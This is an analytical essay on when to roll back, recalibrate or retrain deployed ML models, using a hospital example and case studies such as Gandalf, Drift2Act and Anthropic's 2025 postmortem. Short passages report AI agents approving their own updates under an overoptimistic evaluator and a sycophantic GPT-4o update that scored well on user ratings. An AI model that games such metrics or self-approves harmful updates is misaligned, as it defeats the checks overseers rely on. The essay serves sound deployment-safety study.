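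RAR did avoid needless retraining. Before the added drift or corruption began, it retrained an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrained at every alarm. Some of that policy's early retrainings may have been useful, though, because the underlying real data also drifted.

The separate hold periods helped in one situation, a stream the researchers built so that real drift followed soon after a spell of corruption. In all 30 runs, a fixed hold of 5,000 cases was still blocking retraining when the drift arrived. RAR's hold had ended 146 cases earlier because the inputs were clean again, and its accuracy over the stream was 4.5 points higher. The researchers designed this stream after an earlier one showed no benefit, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often.

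### Acting on a bound on the error rate

RAR acts on estimates of accuracy. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, present a system called Drift2Act that also takes the uncertainty of the estimate into account. It draws a random sample from the last 1,024 or so cases, obtains their true outcomes and computes an upper bound on the current error rate:

bound = error rate in the sample + √{ln[π²n² / (6δ)] / (2n)}

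where n is the number of cases in the sample and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low, here 5%. If the bound is at most 20%, the system chooses among cheap responses such as recalibration. If the bound is higher, it hands cases to people at once and schedules a rollback, or a retraining if it has rolled back too recently.

To choose among the cheap responses, Drift2Act estimates how likely each kind of change is and multiplies these probabilities by the benefit of each response. Lamaakal and colleagues estimated the benefits from simulated drift. This table gives some of them as the fall in the error rate, in percentage points, 150 steps after the response:

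| Kind of change | Recalibrate | Roll back | Retrain | Hand cases to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Covariate shift | 3.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Concept drift | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Change in one subgroup | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Cost of the response | 0.2 | 1.5 | 12 | 0.3 |

If there is a 60% chance that the change is covariate shift and a 40% chance that it is concept drift, a rollback is expected to lower the error rate by 4.8 points. Retraining is expected to lower it by 9.3 points but costs eight times as much. Human review is expected to lower it by 5.9 points, and in these figures it is cheaper and more effective than a rollback for every kind of change. It probably wouldn't stay cheaper, because reviewers have to be paid for as long as they do the work. If its cost of 0.3 recurs at every step, human review will have cost as much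 as a rollback after five steps.

It's also odd that a rollback helps this much, because the simulated changes were in the world and no faulty release preceded them. Perhaps the rollback undid harmful adjustments the model had made to itself, but the paper doesn't explain the benefit.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, which they arranged so that the hospital changed over time. The error rate exceeded 20% at 46 steps with alarms alone, 7 with the controller but without the bound, and 0 with both. On DomainNet, a collection of drawings, paintings and photographs, the counts were 63, 11 and 1.

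These experiments don't isolate rollback's contribution. Lamaakal and colleagues removed, one at a time, the bound, the estimate of the kind of change, the targeted requests for labels and some of the monitors, but never rollback alone. When the system hands cases to people, the error rate covers only the cases the model still handles. Part of the fall from 7 to 0 could therefore come from people taking the hardest cases, and the results don't include how many cases people took.

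The published figures are also inconsistent. With 64 labels, the largest sample the paper's settings allow, the formula adds 30 percentage points to the observed error rate. The bound would exceed 20% even if all 64 predictions were right, so the system would always hand cases to people. Yet the paper reports an unnecessary response at only 10% of steps on Camelyon17. It also reports a total cost of only 58 for a policy that adjusts the model at every step, at a cost of 1 each time, even though recovery from one change on that stream could take 210 steps. The software probably differs from the description, and the violation counts are weak evidence until someone explains the difference.

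A hospital can still use the idea with a larger sample. By the same formula, it needs about 850 labelled patients, or a little over four days of admissions, to certify an error rate below 20% when the observed rate is 10%.

### Recalibrating or retraining

A model whose probabilities are wrong may still rank cases well, and recalibration is then the cheaper repair. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, built a policy on this idea. Each year it measures how far the inputs have moved from those of recent years:

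- If the shift is small, it does nothing.
- If the shift is moderate, it recalibrates, but only if the calibration error is above a limit.
- If the shift is severe, it retrains, and it also recalibrates if calibration or ranking is poor.

They tested it on a set of 1.35 million loans, predicting defaults each year from 2010 to 2018. Retraining cost 5 units and recalibration 1. Volatility here is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error:

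| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never change the model | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Respond to the size of the shift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

The new policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. Those updates should cost 7 units, so the total of 12 presumably includes the initial training. The policy achieved more than half of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost.

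Rahman and Tabassum emphasise the new policy's low volatility, but the confidence intervals of all four policies overlap, and they tested the new policy on the same nine years they used to choose its thresholds. Low volatility also doesn't guarantee low harm, since a model that is equally wrong every year has no volatility. Recalibrating every year made the probabilities more accurate on average, although their accuracy varied more from year to year. A lender that sets interest rates from these probabilities might reasonably prefer yearly recalibration to the new policy.

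The policy also calls for retraining after a severe shift in the inputs, even if the model still ranks and calibrates well. If the shift is harmless, that retraining is unnecessary. The engineer could instead choose based on the model's errors, recalibrating if the probabilities are off and retraining if the ranking has got worse. The policy didn't include rollback, so the study doesn't show whether an older version would have done better in any of those years.

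### From cause to first response

The table applies when there is time to find the cause. If severe or irreversible harm may be under way, the operator should first hand the affected cases to people or pause the system, provided people can do the work safely.

| Cause of failure | Evidence | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm | Errors have not risen, and the alarm doesn't recur | Keep the current version and watch |
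| Fault in the new version | The older version does less harm in a replay on today's cases | Roll back, if the older version passes its safety tests and can read current data |
| Fault in a prompt, filter or threshold | Undoing that one change removes the fault | Undo it and leave the rest |
| Corrupted inputs | Units, missing values or table links have changed | Repair the feed and pause retraining; meanwhile use a version that doesn't need the failed input, or people |
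| A version trained on corrupted data | The older version does better on repaired inputs | Repair the feed, then roll back |
| Outcomes have become rarer or more common | Ranking is stable, but probabilities are too high or too low throughout | Recalibrate, unless people acting on the warnings are preventing the outcomes |
| More cases of a kind the model handles badly | Errors are concentrated in that group | Hand that group to people and collect outcomes for retraining |
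| The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Errors have risen among familiar cases, and the older version fails too | Hand the affected cases to people, then retrain once enough outcomes are known |
| Earlier conditions have returned | A version trained under them does better on current cases | Restore that version |
| Cause unknown | Replay is impossible or gives no clear answer | Have people check a random sample of cases, and try the older version on a small share |

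## Automatic rollback and human understanding

So far a person has chosen the response. The hospital could instead have a program watch a metric and restore the earlier version when the metric gets bad enough. This takes minutes, even at three in the morning. But by the time the engineer comes to work, the nurses' list looks normal again, and there may be little left to show what was wrong with version 7.

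### From metric to reversal

An automatic trigger for the hospital could work like this:

1. After the release of version 7, half the wards get its list and the other half keep version 6's.
2. Every hour, the program computes the same metrics for both halves, such as the share of patients flagged and the error rate among patients whose 24 hours are over.
3. If version 7 does worse by more than a set margin, and there are enough patients to make chance an unlikely explanation, the program gives every ward version 6's list again, with version 6's own threshold and preprocessing.
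4. The program checks that version 6 is running and that the metric has recovered. If it hasn't, the program calls the engineer instead of trying an even older version.

The comparison between wards guards against rolling back a release because of a change it didn't cause. When COVID-19 arrived, the Epic Sepsis Model began to flag far more inpatients. A program that monitored only the share flagged might have restored an older version for no benefit. If the older version had still been running on half the wards, the share would probably have risen there too, and the program would have kept the new release.

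Google has a shared service for such comparisons, described in *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018). It analyses key metrics while a change is live on part of a system, often without any special configuration. The release process can then continue, roll back or alert a person. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Google Cloud, *Canary analysis*), but this estimate doesn't show how many good releases the canaries delayed.

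Automatic triggers are harder to build for models than for ordinary software. Crashes and slow responses show up within seconds, but the hospital has to wait a day to learn whether a prediction was right. Sadeghian and colleagues add that the data may keep shifting during the comparison, and that the drift that prompted retraining may also have corrupted the new version.

The program also needs a rule for hours when no data arrive. If it counts missing data as zero errors, a version that crashes the monitoring appears error-free, but treating missing data as a failure means a network fault can make the program roll back a good release.

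### Microsoft's Gandalf

When servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud start failing, it is hard to tell which update is responsible, or whether any is. By 2020 Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of servers) received several on the same day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that tries to identify the update at fault. The program stops a bad update from spreading and sends a ticket to the team responsible, but people have to roll the update back.

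Gandalf sorts error messages into types and forecasts how often each type should occur, based on the past 30 days. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is abnormal. Each fault then votes for the updates that its server received before the fault and vetoes those that came after it. For a given period after an update, the score is

ln[(votes − vetoes + 1) / (vetoes + 1)]

If 24 faults follow an update within an hour and 2 came before it, the score is ln(23/3), or 2.0. With 20 earlier faults instead of 2, the score falls to ln(5/21), or −1.4, because most of the faults were already occurring. Gandalf adds the scores for the first hour, the first day, the first three days and the whole time since the update, weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1. It attributes a fault to an update only if at least 80% of the servers with the fault had received the update. A classifier trained on past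 cases then decides whether enough servers and customers are affected to justify stopping the update.

The quick version of this analysis takes about 5 minutes and covers the hour before and after an update. A slower version, which takes about 3 hours and covers 30 days, is necessary because some faults appear late. In one case, an update to servers' networking software installed a new driver that conflicted with old firmware, and the servers crashed one to three days later.

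In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on customers' servers. Its decisions to stop these updates were correct 92.4% of the time, and no bad update caused a serious outage. For the services that manage the cloud, it checked more than 1,200 deployments and raised 39 incidents, 2 of them false. It missed 2 real faults. The paper reports a recall of 99.8% for these services, but recall is the share of bad deployments caught, and these counts show that Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 bad deployments, or 94.9%. The 99.8% figure matches the share of approved deployments that were fine, about 1,159 of 1,161.

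Even so, this is far better than the hospital's daily alarm, which was right only 15% of the times it went off. Gandalf wrongly stopped about 0.2% of good deployments, whereas the hospital's alarm went off on 5% of days without a fault. Faults were also rarer at the hospital, occurring on 1% of days, while about 3% of the deployments were bad.

Gandalf can still identify the wrong update as the cause of a failure. One faulty update deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. Later, an update to a customer's operating system failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf identified this second update as the cause. Rolling back the second update might have stopped the errors, but the folder would still have been missing.

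People can also be wrong to overrule an automatic stop. When Gandalf stopped an update to the service that manages computing resources, the team said from experience that the update hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager overruled Gandalf. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage. The team then investigated properly and found that the update had caused the failures.

The program's accuracy depends on what engineers already know about their systems. Developers can give a fault type more weight if it usually means a bug, or less if it is mostly noise. In a test on deployments from early 2019, removing these adjustments for new fault types lowered recall by 73%. Developers changed the weights of only 18 fault types in about six months, but they had to understand the faults well enough to do it.

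### Recent systems and AI agents

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes how Meta evaluates its health checks. Every day, a program compares each verdict with what happened afterwards and estimates how often each check is right. Before changing a check, its owner can see how the new version would have responded to past noise and past faults.

Meta judges its rollback checks partly by whether engineers tried the same change again after a rollback. If the change then goes through without trouble, the rollback looks like a false alarm. This is reasonable for faults that appear every time, but it can be wrong for intermittent ones. For example, a faulty release with a 40% chance of passing its canary has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three attempts if engineers retry it unchanged. Once it passes, the fault is live, and any earlier rollbacks, though correct, may count against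 the check that triggered them.

AI agents have begun to make these decisions too. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes a web service that moved from manual approval to an AI agent, which judged the canary by error rates, response times and use of computing resources, and could trigger a rollback. People kept a switch to turn the agent off and a permanent log of its decisions. The agent's thresholds needed tuning at first. A single service can show that such a setup is workable, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent would be wrong elsewhere.

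Agents that write their own updates pose another problem, because the evaluation used to approve an update may overrate it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulates this with 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed updates each. With a strongly optimistic evaluator, a simple rule for accepting updates led to harm in 2,997 campaigns, and increasing the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 did not change this. A stricter rule led to harm in none. At the smallest sample size, however, the stricter rule's power (roughly, its chance of accepting a good update) was only 53% to 76%, compared with 100% for the simple rule.

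A rollback trigger that uses a biased metric has the same weakness. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had better thumbs-up ratings than its predecessor, so a trigger based on those ratings would have kept it.

### How going back can help people understand

Rolling back is a common way to end an incident in ordinary software. *How to fight production incidents* (2023), a talk about a study of 152 incidents in a large Microsoft service, reports that rollback was the remedy in 22.4% of them.

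A rollback gives engineers time to think. If version 7 stays in service, the engineer has to look for the fault while the nurses wait and new patients arrive. Once version 6 is back, the engineer can spend the afternoon comparing the two versions. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* makes a similar argument for all standard emergency measures, saying that nobody has to wake an expert at 2 a.m. if the measure will hold until morning.

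Rolling back a model can also restore behaviour that people know how to work with. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of changing that behaviour. People in an online game repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI's advice, and learned from experience when it tended to be wrong. When an update made the AI more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust it, people and the AI together did worse than before. Updates that kept the AI's errors where people expected them improved the joint result.

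For nurses, the errors that matter most are the ones they have no reason to expect. If version 7 has been in service for two days, nurses still remember how version 6 behaves, and a rollback restores that behavior. After six months, they are used to version 7. They may have learned to trust it on dialysis patients, and after a rollback they would trust version 6 on those patients too, although it is usually wrong about them. A late rollback therefore breaks their expectations again, as another update would.

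The experiment measured a real effect, but its participants were online workers doing a simple, repetitive task with quick feedback. Nurses see the consequences of a wrong score hours later, if at all, so they might take longer to learn how a model behaves.

### What automation can take away

The classic argument on the other side comes from factories and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automating a job leaves people with its hardest parts and less practice at them. Skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a plant behaves only by running it. Operators who have spent months watching a screen are therefore out of practice when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over.

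Engineers also lack a picture of what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who wakes up to an automatic rollback doesn't get that time. This does little harm if the rollback worked, but if it failed, the engineer starts with a system that has just changed twice.

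Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In an industrial plant, a controller that keeps correcting a variable may conceal a problem until it is too large to control. The same could happen in a hospital where the program withdraws every second release. The nurses' list would stay acceptable while the training data kept getting worse, and nobody would look for the cause because each rollback seemed to fix the problem.

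Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with some support from experiments on process operators and pilots. Her point about skills probably applies less directly to software, because engineers, unlike pilots, can study a fault at leisure afterward. Her point about knowledge seems to apply better, since engineers who never diagnose a failing model have no other obvious way to learn what failure looks like.

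Evidence from software is thinner. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed reports from the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. A keyword search for terms such as "automated" and "load balancer" found 459 reports, and 189 remained after a closer reading. In 75% of these automation-related incidents, people had to step in to resolve the problem. Nash also found cases in which automation made things worse.

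The figure shows that people are usually still needed in failures serious enough to report. It doesn't mean that automation fails 75% of the time. When a program reverses a bad release within minutes, usually nobody writes a public report, so the collection contains mostly cases that automation didn't resolve.

Alarms also lose their effect if there are too many. Jessica Ancker and colleagues measured this among primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017). For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. However, they did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. Li and colleagues report something similar at Azure, though without measuring the effect: developers who had wasted time on false alarms stopped trusting the monitoring.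 People could eventually start to ignore repeated messages that a model has been withdrawn, especially if earlier withdrawals turned out to be false alarms.

Automatic rollback can also mislead users. If a program switches model versions at night, nurses may see a patient's score drop from 30% in the evening to 14% in the morning. Without a notice, they might think the patient has improved.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

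In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, though the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes all three:

| Fault | Start | Effect | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests reached servers configured for very long texts: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Engineers repaired the routing from 4 September |
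| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | Engineers reversed the change by 2 September |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 25 August | The system sometimes dropped the most probable word | Engineers reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3, and also for Sonnet 4 |

The faults overlapped and affected different models on different machines, so users' reports contradicted each other. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. On 29 August a routine change to how the company distributes requests sent more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but nobody immediately connected them to the change.

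At least one reversal seems to have come before a full explanation. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice from the end of August in which Anthropic said it had rolled back a new version of its inference stack, the software that runs the models, for Opus 4.1. The rollback ended 56.5 hours of degraded answers. Anthropic gave no more specific cause in the notice, but the dates match the second fault, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days. The engineers had fixed the model in which they noticed the problem, but they apparently didn't yet understand it well enough to see that the same change was harming Sonnet 4.

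It is less clear whether the engineers knew the cause of the third fault before they reversed the change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, describes the fault in its 9 September update only as "a separate bug" that the company has resolved. The company first announced that it had identified the root causes on 12 September, eight days after it first reversed the change, but the engineers may have known the cause earlier. On Sonnet 4, they clearly acted without that knowledge, since they couldn't reproduce the fault despite extensive work and reversed the change anyway as a precaution.

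The history of this fault shows how a rollback can hide a problem. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system occasionally dropped the most probable word and added a workaround. Anthropic explains in a fuller version of the account that by August 2025 they had traced the behaviour to a mismatch in numerical precision, which they could reproduce with a small test program. They rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words.

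Going back to the old code presumably restored the workaround and hid the second fault again. If the engineers had stopped there, the next person to tidy the code could have exposed it again. Instead, they kept investigating, worked with the compiler's developers on a fix, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 went differently. Users had complained since early March, but Anthropic could not at first reproduce the faults. Two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from its engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause and then fixed the bug instead of rolling back. They also removed lines from the prompt one at a time, found that a line limiting the length of answers lowered one evaluation score by 3%, and immediately reversed that change. In that case the explanation came before the reversal,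 although the company was already looking for the cause of the problems when it introduced the line.

### Keeping the evidence

A program can save the evidence before it restores the old version. At the hospital, this would include a sample of recent records as version 7 received them, its scores, its settings and the contents of its caches. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends also keeping the versions of outside tools, a record of how requests were being routed and any steps needed to convert stored data. Copying should take seconds. If it takes longer, the program should roll back first and then copy what remains.

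Anthropic's case suggests that such records would help. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones, so they often couldn't examine the faulty answers. The hospital has similar privacy duties to its patients. It could decide in advance who may see the saved records and when to delete them, which is easier than negotiating access during an incident.

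Saved inputs aren't always enough to reproduce a fault. Anthropic's third fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. It helps to keep version 7 running silently on copies of new cases, as some hospitals did with the old sepsis model after replacing it. Nurses see only version 6's list, while the engineer can watch the fault as it happens. This takes extra computing, and it can't reproduce a fault that depends on how nurses respond to version 7's list.

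Every rollback should also come with a reason that people can check, such as "version 7 missed 9 of 40 transfers since Monday, version 6 missed 3 of 38". Li and colleagues found that engineers who were sceptical at first came to trust Gandalf once it showed where the faults had occurred and how they compared with earlier levels. This is the builders' own experience, not an experiment, but it fits the case of the overruled warning at Azure, where the team investigated properly only after a second warning strengthened the evidence.

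A required form is less likely to help. Bainbridge mentions that plants used to make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the hospital asks for a cause after each reversal, the answer will probably often be "model drift". It could instead ask for a test that version 7 fails and version 6 passes.

The hospital could also use such a test to decide when version 7 may return. The Retrain-Alert-Rollback policy of Sadeghian and colleagues instead uses a hold period, which can end without anyone having explained the fault. Blocking the version until someone explains the fault prevents the repeated attempts that let an intermittent fault through. But that rule would have been too strict for Sonnet 4, where engineers never managed to reproduce the problem. The hospital could also let version 7 return if the engineer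 removes the suspected part, as Anthropic did with the approximate method.

An explanation can also be right but incomplete, like the one Anthropic's engineers had for the precision mismatch when they deleted the workaround. A test that runs before every later release protects better than an explanation alone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who objected that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results. Someone has to read them, so the test can't block a faulty release automatically.

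Notices to users are easy to add, but they may have little effect. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it explained the change inside the product and later added startup notices reminding users that they could raise it. Most users kept the lower setting. The hospital's notice should therefore require as little action from its readers as possible. A line above the list could read "Scores come from version 6 since 02:10; compare them only with scores after that time", and the software could hide the older scores.

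Bainbridge suggests letting operators control a plant by hand for a short time each shift, or else giving them simulator practice. For rare faults she recommends training in general strategies, because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. O'Reilly likewise warns that emergency measures nobody uses won't work when needed. The hospital could have each engineer carry out a rollback by hand every few months and diagnose a fault that a colleague has planted. The evidence for this comes from other industries and from incidents like GitHub's slow recovery in 2018.

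What engineers learn rarely reaches other organisations. For *Anatomy of a Fix*, Georgiev (2025) used a language model to classify 1,268 recent reports from the VOID's collection by how each incident ended, and it found no specific remedy in 76% of them. The model's classifications matched Georgiev's own reading of 127 reports fairly well, so the figure is probably roughly right. A hospital that wants to know how often rollbacks succeed elsewhere will find little evidence.

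### When the program should act alone

Suppose an alarm goes off at 11 p.m. and the engineer will look at it at 7 a.m. The program can reverse the release now or leave the decision until morning. If version 7 is at fault, someone has to switch versions either way, and acting now prevents eight hours of harm. If it isn't, acting now means eight hours on the older version and two unnecessary switches, one in each direction. Assuming the engineer makes the right choice in the morning, the program should act alone when

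p × g > (1 − p) × (h + 2C)

where p is the chance that version 7 is at fault, g is the harm a rollback would prevent in those eight hours if so, h is the harm version 6 would do if not, and C is the cost of a switch.

With the hospital's earlier figures for an ordinary fault, g is 0.24 late transfers, h is 0.10 and C is 0.2, so the program should act alone if p exceeds 68%. For a fault that does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 17%. At 15%, the daily alarm is below both thresholds. The same alarm on the morning after a release had an 82% chance of being real. If the release is the likely cause, that is high enough for the program to act alone even on an ordinary fault.

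The threshold depends on how quickly a person would respond. If an engineer on call can decide within half an hour, the threshold for the severe fault rises from 17% to 73%, because a short wait does little harm. Automation is therefore most useful at night, in small teams and for faults that do harm within minutes.

The program could also pause the list. In the earlier example, the burden of extra checks by nurses was equivalent to 0.5 late transfers a day, or 0.17 over eight hours. If there is a 15% chance of a severe fault, pausing prevents 0.36 late transfers on average. So the program could pause the list when it shouldn't yet roll back, provided enough nurses are on duty.

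Bainbridge drew a similar distinction for industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she would automate it. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If no reliable automatic response exists for such a failure and the damage would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, well-practised people can act first and work out the cause afterwards.

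The three ways of deciding compare roughly as follows. The times assume a trigger as fast as Gandalf's quick analysis, and the last column is a judgement based on the cases above, since none of these studies measured learning directly:

| Who decides | Time until reversal | Main weakness | What people learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program alone | Minutes | Good releases disappear, and faults return later | Little, unless someone happens to investigate |
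| A person, after a warning | Half an hour to a night | Harm continues, and the person may overrule a correct warning | Most, because the fault is still live when they look |
| The program, with a review afterwards | Minutes | The review becomes a formality | Nearly as much, if the program saved the evidence |

For the hospital, the third arrangement seems best in the first days after a release, when version 6 is still ready to run and the release is the most likely cause of trouble. The engineer should review each rollback the next working day, while version 7 keeps running silently. Later, when more alarms come from changes in patients or data, a person should decide whether to roll back.

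The program should also reverse a release only once. If the metric stays bad on version 6, the program should pause the list and wake the engineer. The cause probably lies elsewhere, and further switching can make matters worse, as removing the new code did at Knight Capital.
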